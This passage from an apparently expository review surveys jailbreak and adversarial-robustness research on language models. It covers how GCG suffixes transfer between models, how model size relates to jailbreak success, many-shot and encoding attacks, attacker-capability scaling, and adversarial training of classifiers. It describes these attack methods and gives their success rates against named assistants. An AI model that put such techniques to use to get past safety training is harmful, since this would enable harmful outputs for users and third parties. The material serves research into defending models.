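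With these reservations, the table helps explain why the June experiment failed. GBDA was still ineffective on Vicuna and Llama 2 with a better target, so its search was at fault there. But AutoPrompt could break Vicuna once it had a suitable target. It was published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, in a paper about the knowledge stored in language models. Someone who ran it in 2022 with the targets then in use could still have concluded that it was too weak.

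It is less clear how much the gradient, which all these searches use, contributes to their success. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3-4B with and without the gradient. Their attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document for an AI agent to read and carry out. About 33% of attacks succeeded when GCG proposed swaps at random, compared with about 25% when it used the gradient to propose them. The experiment covered one small model and a different goal from jailbreaking, but it suggests that trying many swaps and measuring each one's actual loss may matter more than using the gradient to shortlist them.

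### Does one suffix work on every model?

Wallace and colleagues had noted in 2019 that universal attacks often transfer between models, and the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to extend this to assistants. Meade and colleagues disputed that. They built suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on other open models with the same requests they had built them on. They reported how much the suffix raised the success rate over that of the plain request, rather than the raw success rate.

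For Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero. Developers had trained all three on preferences between replies, using reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation. Most of the vulnerable models had been trained only on examples of good replies, as Vicuna had. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, in either direction.

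Running the search on a preference-trained model didn't help much. Suffixes built on Llama 2 13B Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. HarmBench reports a 28.0% success rate for GCG on this model with a separate suffix for each request. The gap between the two studies is smaller when HarmBench uses one suffix for many requests, which lowers its success rate to 8.7%.

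Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes don't exist.

HarmBench's own transfer test supports a position between the two. Mazeika and colleagues built suffixes on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models together. On Qwen 7B Chat, which the search had never seen, success rose from 7.0% with the plain request to 48.4% with the suffixes. On Llama 2 70B Chat it rose from zero to 15.2%, so transfer within that family is possible. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4 it rose only from 10.0% to 14.0%, and on Claude 2 from 0.0% to 1.2%. The comparison has to include the plain request because some models often comply without a suffix. On Starling 7B, the transferred suffixes succeeded 75.0% of the time, but the plain request succeeded 65.0% of the time.

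Later work has tried to explain the unevenness. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 requests. They measured what the suffixes did to the "refusal direction", which is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones:

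v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless).

If a is the model's hidden state for a request and a′ its hidden state once the suffix is attached, the suffix's "push" is

a·v − a′·v.

Suffixes transferred better when they had a large push, meaning that they made the request look less like something to refuse. Requests that already activated the refusal direction only weakly were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one predicted very little about transfer. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

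Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 1B, the harder model to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. Attackers may therefore get more transferable suffixes by building them on a well-defended model, although this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) adds that jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. An attacker can increase this similarity by training their own model on the target's harmless replies. Vicuna's makers had in effect done this by training it on ChatGPT's replies, which is consistent with GCG's high success rate on GPT-3.5. The paper also warns that weak judges exaggerate how often jailbreaks transfer.

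Ball and colleagues call transfer well established, while Meade and colleagues call triggers "not universal". Both can be right, since transfer can happen without being reliable. Calling triggers "universal" was reasonable across requests, at least on the model where the search took place, but too strong across models.

### Old suffixes on newer assistants

Suffixes made on small open models mostly fail against the leading assistants of 2025 and 2026. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried each of 100 requests up to 15 times, with and without GCG suffixes, and scored the responses with the HarmBench judge. Against GPT-3.5, 99% of the requests succeeded with suffixes and 56% without. The rates were 15% and 7% for GPT-4o, from 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, they were 2% with suffixes and 5% without.

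*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for transferred GCG suffixes on GPT-5, and attributes low rates on such models mainly to separate filters that check the output. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer with prompt injection strings that had all worked on Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded in 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen3 models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen3 family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

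Several things could explain this. Developers know about GCG and may have trained on its output, filters may catch the gibberish suffixes, or the newer assistants may be too different from the small models researchers use to build them. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these explanations apply to a proprietary system.

The low rates also don't measure worst-case robustness, because a suffix carried over from another model is a static test, as AdvGLUE was. An adaptive test would run the search on GPT-5 itself, which requires weights that only OpenAI has. The search has improved too. In *Claudini* (2026), algorithms designed by an AI model beat GCG and many of its refinements when they were all compared together.

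Other attacks still work. Luo and Han also tested an attack that disguises the request inside a structured task. With 36 tries per request, it jailbroke GPT-4o on 98% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4 on 60%. Newer models do better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt and discards the less promising versions. The attack succeeded on between 5.0% and 8.8% of the harmful goals, counting only jailbreaks that at least four of five judge models confirmed.

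## Model size and jailbreaks: what the comparisons show

The newest assistants resist old jailbreak suffixes, and they are probably larger than the assistants of 2023, although developers do not publish their sizes. They have also had years of extra safety work, so their resistance may not come from size. Comparisons within one model family are better evidence about the effect of size.

### Crowdworkers against three sizes of model

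The first large test of this kind appeared a few months before ChatGPT. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get something harmful out of a model. In each attempt, a worker chatted with a randomly assigned model, usually for up to four turns, and picked the more harmful of two replies to each message. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

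Each size of model came in four versions with different safety treatments.

| Treatment | What it does | Attacks at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | One sample conversation in the prompt, no safety measure | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted model | Fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | Flat |
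| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and a second model picks the two least harmful | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | Flat |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training pushes the model towards replies that the second model scores highly | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | Harder to attack |

The second model is a preference model, which Ganguli and colleagues trained on the workers' choices to predict which replies people find less harmful. They also used its score for the worst reply in each conversation to measure the trends in the table.

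Size helped only with reinforcement learning, most likely because only this treatment trained the model itself to avoid harmful replies, though Ganguli and colleagues did not test this explanation. A larger model may generalise better from the feedback used in this training. The plain and prompted models had no training against harmful replies, so there was no particular reason for larger versions to give fewer of them. Rejection sampling only chooses among replies that the prompted model has already written. It was also the hardest treatment to attack at every size, often because its replies were evasive, so it had less room to improve. At 52 billion parameters, the reinforcement-learning model had caught up with rejection sampling.

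Some of this trend may come from the way the researchers measured it. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to maximise a preference model's score, then judged them by the same kind of score. They also paired each model with a preference model of its own size, so the largest assistant probably had the best training signal too. The workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size for any treatment, but those ratings are noisy. When three other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

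Anthropic's staff found informally that they could get harmful replies from the reinforcement-learning model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that did not appear in the workers' data. The trend therefore describes how the models held up against typical attackers, not their worst-case robustness.

Another result supports the older warning about static test sets. Anthropic had previously found that the 14-conversation prompt made models less toxic on fixed prompts, especially at 52 billion parameters, but it made no clear difference against people who could adapt. A careful reader in 2022 could have concluded that size alone does not protect a model but might make safety training work better.

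### HarmBench: six families, mostly at two sizes

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, but large differences between families. They compared models from 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families, under four attacks, using HarmBench's standard requests and judge. The table gives GCG's success rate on the 200 standard requests for the six families that have GCG results at more than one size.

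| Family | 7 billion | 13 or 14 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 34.5% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Orca 2 | 56.0% | 58.0% | – |
| Baichuan 2 | 80.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Qwen Chat | 79.5% | 83.5% | – |
| Koala | 82.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Vicuna | 90.0% | 87.0% | – |

Llama 2 Chat was about as vulnerable to jailbreaks at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion. With only 200 requests per model, even the eight-point gap between the 13 and 70 billion versions could be due to chance.

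The range is narrower than "7 to 70 billion" suggests, because five of the six families only double in size in this comparison. Qwen has a 72 billion version, on which Mazeika and colleagues ran other attacks, and the effect of size depended on the attack. AutoDAN, which evolves long handwritten jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 62.5% of requests at 7 billion parameters and 31.5% at 72 billion. The success rate of fixed jailbreak prompts written by people rose from 28.4% to 42.2%, and PAIR's hardly changed. Model size can therefore have sizeable effects on particular attacks even though there is no overall correlation.

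Mazeika and colleagues present their result as a revision of Ganguli and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible. GCG uses the target model's gradients, which crowdworkers could not do. The human-written jailbreaks in HarmBench are closer to the crowdworkers' attacks, but they succeeded less than 1% of the time on every size of Llama 2 Chat, so a larger model could not have shown an improvement.

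Copyright requests were an exception, as the largest models produced protected text more often. For these requests, HarmBench checks whether the text appears in the output, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce it. The higher rate may therefore reflect greater ability, not weaker refusals.

### Small models and two opposite trends

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from AdvGLUE's makers, tested many more models, all of them small. They put 70 harmful questions to each of 59 assistants, which came from 15 families and had between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 12 methods, including asking directly, and scored the replies with HarmBench's judge.

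They measured the effect of size with a rank correlation, ρ, which is positive if larger models tend to be more vulnerable. For the average success rate across all 12 methods, ρ was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. But larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks written largely in meaningful language, AutoDAN (ρ = +0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (ρ = +0.50). SimpleAdaptive adds an optimised suffix to an elaborate prompt template. Both correlations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

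The StableLM 2 family is an example of how an average can hide this. Wang and colleagues included its 12-billion-parameter version as a larger comparison model.

| Method | 1.6 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| AutoDAN | 65.7% | 85.7% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0% | 94.3% |
| Average of all 12 methods | 68.0% | 51.4% |

The larger model refused far more plain requests, but more of the elaborate attacks succeeded against it. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that it was moderately safer.

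Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' abilities, since a weak model may not be able to follow a long, complicated jailbreak. MobiLlama, with half a billion parameters, complied with 52.9% of plain requests. It complied with only 1.4% under Crescendo, which starts with harmless conversation and gradually steers it towards the forbidden subject, and with none under AutoDAN. Because these rates are lower than the rate for plain requests, they don't show that the model resisted the attacks. Wang and colleagues also checked the relevance of the replies and found that the model families that seemed to resist complex attacks were the most likely to reply off-topic.

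Ability scores gave a clearer pattern than parameter counts. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, complied with fewer plain requests (ρ = −0.71) but were more vulnerable to the Crescendo (ρ = +0.54) and SimpleAdaptive (ρ = +0.55) attacks. The amount of text a model can read at once also mattered. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini have the same number of parameters, but one accepts prompts of up to 4,000 tokens and the other up to 128,000. AutoDAN succeeded on 17.1% of questions with the 4,000-token version and 32.9% with the 128,000-token version, and Crescendo succeeded on 37.1% and 48.6%, respectively.

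These are correlations among models that developers had already released, which differ in many ways besides ability and size. Even the two StableLM models, which come from one family, can differ in data or fine-tuning. The AutoDAN result also doesn't hold for HarmBench's Qwen models, where the attack was much less effective at 72 billion parameters than at smaller sizes. The extra understanding that helps an attacker at 2 billion parameters may be common to all models by 7 billion. Beyond that, further ability might mainly help a model recognise the attack, although neither study tested this.

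### What seven models can show

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 250 prompts, divided equally among plain requests, role play, hypothetical framing, claims to override the model's instructions, and disguised text. The prompts' overall success rate ranged from 17.2% for Llama 3 8B to 62.0% for Mistral 7B. Larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and success rate, but a correlation at least that strong would turn up about one time in eight if size had no effect (p = 0.12).

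Niloy and Rahaman's data can't support their conclusion that size does not predict robustness. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a strong relationship could easily fail to reach significance. A rough 95% confidence interval around the observed correlation of −0.64 runs from −0.94 to +0.22, a range that includes both a very strong benefit of size and a slight harm.

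The sign of the correlation also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Niloy and Rahaman counted partially harmful replies, such as those with heavy caveats, as well as fully harmful ones. Counting only the fully harmful replies in their table changes the correlation from −0.64 to about +0.32. That figure is no more reliable, because only 2.6% of replies overall were fully harmful. The judge, Phi-4, was also the largest model in the comparison, so it graded its own replies. The researchers had not yet properly checked its verdicts against human judgments. Even with a perfect judge, seven models from five developers would be too few to isolate the effect of size, because each developer trains its models differently.

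### Attacks that need a capable target

A model may have to understand a jailbreak for it to work, so a more capable model can be open to some attacks that would fail on a weaker one. The older tests on classifiers could not have shown this. TextFooler alters a review without changing its correct label, so understanding the altered review better can only help the model.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks that help explain this. One is what they call competing objectives. Developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may ask for a reply that opens with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the assistant tends to follow it, and a refusal would then be an implausible continuation.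 On GPT-4 this succeeded for 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the researchers asked for an opening of "Hello!" instead, which is evidence that the wording of the opening mattered.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so an assistant may have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a large model may have learned to read an unusual encoding from Internet text without being trained to refuse harmful requests written in it.

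Wei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they describe as the smaller model. The table gives success rates on the 32 requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% |
| Encoded request and encoded reply | 3% | 34% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did not refuse the encoded requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear, usually because it couldn't understand the request. GPT-4 had gained some resistance to role play, but it could understand the encoded requests, which made it vulnerable to them. It still struggled with a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues expected that a later model might learn to read that too.

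Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up would solve neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, so a larger model trained in the same way has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse, because every new ability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. They conclude that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't decode.

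This one pair of models gives limited evidence about scale, because OpenAI also gave GPT-4 more safety training than GPT-3.5 and made other changes. The comparison does show that an attack can fail unless the model has a particular ability. Niloy and Rahaman's disguised prompts did not work better on larger models. They drew harmful or partly harmful replies from every model 56–72% of the time. But these models covered a narrow range of sizes, and the judge rated only 7.1% of the replies to disguised prompts as fully harmful.

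The two causes remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the reasons for jailbreaks are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually. The proposed explanation is that safety training did not cover the combination. This fits an earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that their most effective single attack on GPT-4, which succeeded on 94% of requests, combined several simpler ones.

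### Learning from hundreds of bad examples

Many-shot jailbreaking offers better evidence about size because it comes from models of one family. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. The attack did not work on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with 5 exchanges but worked consistently with 256.

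They found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law. If n is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply is

C n^(−α) + K,

where a lower value means that the reply is more likely. C largely determines how unlikely the reply is when there are few examples, α measures how fast the model learns from more of them, and K is the level that the curve approaches in the end.

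Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally had a higher α, so attacks on them needed fewer examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose K is 0 and the attack works once the value falls to a quarter of C. The attacker then needs n = 4^(1/α) examples, which is 256 for a model with α = 0.25 and 16 for a model with α = 0.5.

Anil and colleagues followed the same curve during ordinary safety training and found that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the harmful reply less likely at the start of the curve but did not lower α. In the invented example, training that doubles C would raise the number of examples needed from 256 to 4,096 for the slower learner, but only from 16 to 64 for the faster one. Training therefore increases the number of examples the attack needs without preventing it, and the increase is smaller for a model that learns quickly.

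The attack exploits a model's useful ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks this way, so removing the weakness might also make the model worse at those tasks. GPT-3 could already learn tasks from examples in its prompt by 2020. But the robustness tests for classifiers could not exploit this ability, because a fine-tuned BERT does not learn new tasks from its input.

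Anil and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that greater size can make an assistant easier to attack, but that evidence covers only one developer and one type of attack. They label the models from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. They also compare sizes using the probability of a harmful reply, which can change a lot before the assistant's actual behaviour does.

### When the attacker's ability varies too

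Most comparisons keep the attacker the same while the target grows. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied both the attacker and the target. They used language models as attackers, after removing their safety training so they wouldn't refuse to take part. They tested over 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets, on 50 HarmBench requests. The attacks were PAIR, Crescendo and two others in which a model writes persuasive or misleading prompts. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request.

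Attackers' success rate rose almost linearly with their capability, measured by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. Success fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then rapidly once it was higher. The gap between the attacker's and target's scores therefore predicted success better than either score alone.

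Panfilov and colleagues write the gap as δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of attacker and target as fractions, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a typical target, the best success rate that an attacker achieves is roughly given by

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. The formula gives it a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against one of equal ability, and 5% against one that scores 0.85. A new attacker that scored 0.85 would succeed 31% of the time against that last target. An assistant whose weights never change therefore becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a better model for attackers to use.

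This helps explain why studies disagree about size. When the attacker's ability is roughly fixed, as with a crowdworker or a small language model, a larger and more capable target may look safer. GCG doesn't depend on clever arguments, and its success on Llama 2 Chat did not fall with size. Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't need a clever attacker either, because it relies on the target's own ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

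Panfilov and colleagues expect people to become less effective attackers as models surpass them. Their forecast assumes that people score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and that the four attacks represent what people can do. They acknowledge that people, unlike these attacks, carry discoveries from one request to the next, and that better attacks would shift the curve. The low success rates on Anthropic's 2026 models fit the forecast, but more safety work by the company could explain them equally well.

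The curve also leaves out four of the 29 targets: Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They were much more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict, even against far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests.

### Size and what usually comes with it

Safety training looks much more important than size when two assistants share a starting point. HarmBench's versions of Vicuna were fine-tuned from Llama 2, which Meta also used to make Llama 2 Chat. GCG's success rates on the 7-billion-parameter versions of the two assistants differ by 55 points. Because these versions have the same size and pretraining data, the gap must come from what their developers did afterwards. Making Llama 2 Chat ten times larger changed its rate by less than two points.

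Results from small models support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained to reason on output from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, or its relatives. Jailbreaks had an average success rate of 28.9% against the model whose training examples largely lacked safety content, compared with 6.7% and 1.6% against the two whose examples included reasoning about safety.

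However, more training after pretraining does not always make a model safer. In most of the pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, models with an added stage of direct preference optimisation were easier to jailbreak than versions without it. For MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model, the average jailbreak success rate was 60.5% with this stage and 41.7% without. By contrast, Meade and colleagues had found that models trained on preferences were more resistant to transferred suffixes. The content of the preferences probably explains the difference, since training that rewards only helpfulness can teach a model to stop refusing.

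The effect of training data is harder to separate from that of size because developers rarely publish enough about their data. Among the small models, those trained on more text complied with fewer plain requests (ρ = −0.49), but they were no better at resisting Crescendo or SimpleAdaptive. On average, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Phi-3 Mini than against Llama 3.2 3B, although Phi-3 Mini was trained on about a third as much text. The difference may reflect better-chosen data or, as Wang and colleagues point out, different safety training.

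Release date is an equally poor substitute for any of these. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have been trained against more of the known attacks, which could produce much of the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found. But if time alone made assistants safer, the oldest Llama models in the study should have been the easiest to break. Instead, those four models are the exceptions to the curve, and later Llama models follow the general trend.

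The prediction that size alone would not protect assistants has held up well, partly for a reason nobody could have found by testing BERT. Whether size helps at all once safety training is in place is less certain. Ganguli and colleagues found that it did, HarmBench found no effect, and Anil and colleagues found that it made one attack easier. Each study used a different attack and a different measure of success. None included classifiers, so they can't show whether size affects label flipping and jailbreaks in the same way. That requires running one attack on both classifiers and assistants, as researchers at FAR.AI later did.

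## One attack on classifiers and chat models: the FAR.AI scaling study

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from the Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI, used GCG to try to change classifiers' labels and get past chat assistants' refusals. It covered many more model sizes than the studies of BERT had. Larger classifiers were harder to fool on some tasks but not others, while larger assistants were steadily harder to break.

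### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of ten language models built for research. All ten were pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size. To make a classifier, the researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that predicts a label, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. These classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, a 1,500-fold range.

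The other family was Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are much more capable than Pythia, but Alibaba has not released their training data. The researchers built classifiers from the plain pretrained versions. For the refusal task they used the "Instruct" versions, chat assistants with safety training.

The table shows the six classification tasks, with the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers reached before any attack.

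| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations shows a more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |
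| Helpful | Which of two conversations shows a more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |

The refusal task used harmful questions from StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o classified the assistant's response as answering the question.

All three attacks add meaningless tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken tries up to 1,280 random sets of ten tokens. GCG uses the gradient to search for ten tokens. BEAST is a black-box attack that builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step, it extends each of seven unfinished suffixes in seven ways and keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

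Adding a suffix leaves the original text intact, which largely avoids the invalid examples that TextFooler produced. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore anything after the second password or word, so no suffix can change the correct answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand.

### Counting only what the model first got right

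An attack counts only on examples that the model handled correctly beforehand, by giving the right label or by refusing. The success rate is

(right before the attack and wrong after it) / (right before the attack).

This matters most for the refusal task. Without an attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant refused 55.6% of the harmful questions and the largest refused 98.1%. Suppose an attack breaks one in five of each assistant's refusals. If the researchers counted every harmful answer, they would report 44.4 + 0.2 × 55.6 ≈ 56% for the small assistant and 1.9 + 0.2 × 98.1 ≈ 22% for the large one. The large assistant would look far more resistant, although the attack worked equally well on both. Counting only the questions that each assistant first refused gives 20% for both.

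The two assistants are still tested on different questions under this rule. The small one gets only the questions it refused, which are probably the more blatant ones, while the large one gets nearly all the questions. If anything, this should favour the small assistant, so it is unlikely to explain why the larger ones did better.

The rule works less well when a classifier's accuracy is close to chance. A model that classified 22% of the Helpful examples reliably and chose at random on the rest would score 61%, about the same as Pythia. Nearly two-thirds of its correct answers would be correct by chance, and those would probably flip easily.

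### Film reviews, spam and word length

Larger models appeared much more robust on film reviews, where GCG flipped almost 100% of the smallest Pythia model's correct labels but under 20% of the largest one's. On spam, however, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate. Size made no difference on WordLength.

The Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly inconsistent. Larger ones were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but they were not more robust on Spam and showed no clear advantage on Helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Another possible reason is that much of Qwen2.5's pretraining text was generated by larger models. In a February 2025 version of the paper, Howe and colleagues suggested that small models might learn enough from such text to match large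 ones on an easy task like Spam, but not on a harder one like Harmless.

These were short attacks. GCG ran for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and for two on the other classification tasks, because the researchers wanted success rates that were not all close to 0% or 100%. The largest Pythia's result on film reviews therefore shows that it usually survived a brief search, and a longer one would have done more damage. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attacker's compute (the number of arithmetic operations the attack uses), the results roughly follow

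log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b.

When successes are rare, the success rate ρ is approximately proportional to κᵃ, so if a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the success rate. On IMDB and Spam, a was generally lower for larger Pythia models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, model size hardly affected a.

Chance accounts for some of the unevenness. In the first version of this work, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random starting values and from slightly different points near the end of pretraining. These changes altered robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size. That considerably weakens the older comparisons of BERT-base and BERT-large, because a study that tests one pretrained copy of each can't separate the effect of a threefold difference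 in size from luck in pretraining.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found an equally irregular relationship between size and robustness in reward models, which score an assistant's replies. It tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which had received adversarial training, to the researchers' knowledge. Models with 3 billion parameters were generally the most robust, but an attack that inserts sentences became more successful as size increased.

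### Why larger assistants kept refusing

On the refusal task, GCG succeeded less often with each increase in model size. Howe and colleagues believe safety training is the reason. The Instruct models had received it and the classifiers had not, and the team's training experiments suggested that larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. This fits what Ganguli and colleagues found in Anthropic's models, where size helped only after reinforcement learning.

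The explanation is plausible but untested. The Spam classifier and the assistant differ in task and output as well as in safety training, so any of these differences could be responsible. A direct test would be to attack assistants of each size with and without refusal training. It would also require knowing how much safety training each size received, which outsiders can't determine for Qwen2.5.

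Model size affected refusals in the Qwen2.5 family, although the spam results alone suggested that it would not. The Harmless classifiers were a better guide. Even with one attack and one model family, a forecast from classifiers to assistants depended on which classification task was used.

### Training classifiers against GCG

To test how model size affects the benefit of adversarial training, the researchers adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from 8 GCG steps to 64 over the course of training. They trained the largest Pythia models for five rounds and the smallest for 60, to keep total compute roughly similar.

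On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each example took more compute to process. In the 2024 experiments, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four, and its training used slightly less compute. Howe and colleagues also found that a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

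It is less clear that larger models gain more from the training. According to the 2024 version, they respond substantially better to it. According to the 2025 version, large and small models benefit proportionally, so a large model keeps any initial advantage but does not extend it. If so, a larger model may need fewer rounds partly because it starts ahead. That would weaken the explanation for the refusal results, because that explanation depends on training creating an advantage where none existed.

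The training also protected against some attacks the models had not seen. Classifiers trained against GCG resisted the weaker BEAST attack at every size. When the researchers inserted the GCG tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens went at the start, no size was reliably protected, though the researchers ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute. The lack of reliable protection is a serious limitation because someone writing a jailbreak can put the hostile text anywhere in the message.

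Whether a larger model's defence transfers better to a new attack can also depend on how strong that attack is. In 2024, classifiers trained only against random suffixes resisted a ten-step GCG attack well if they had more than 100 million parameters, but smaller ones did not. In the later experiments, with a 128-step attack, the smaller classifiers benefited more from this training.

### Attack compute against defence compute

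Developers can spend more on training, and attackers can spend more on searching. Howe and colleagues compared the two for Pythia spam classifiers. Let D be the compute that a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the compute that an attacker needs per email for GCG to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted A against D with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line with slope s means

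A = c Dˢ,

for some constant c. If the defender doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2ˢ to keep the same success rate. With a slope of exactly 1, both sides have to double their spending. At every size tested, the slope was below 1.

Suppose s = 0.5, an invented value. When the defender doubles the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as much compute as before. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times the original compute, while the attacker needs only 32 times its own. If the attacker also doubles its compute each time, the success rate rises above 2%.

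The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not their totals. The defender does adversarial training once, while the attacker needs compute for each email. On this plot, adversarial training used up to around 1% of pretraining compute, whereas attacking one email used about a millionth of pretraining compute or less. A developer of a widely used assistant might accept a slope below 1 if adversarial training made each attack require enough compute.

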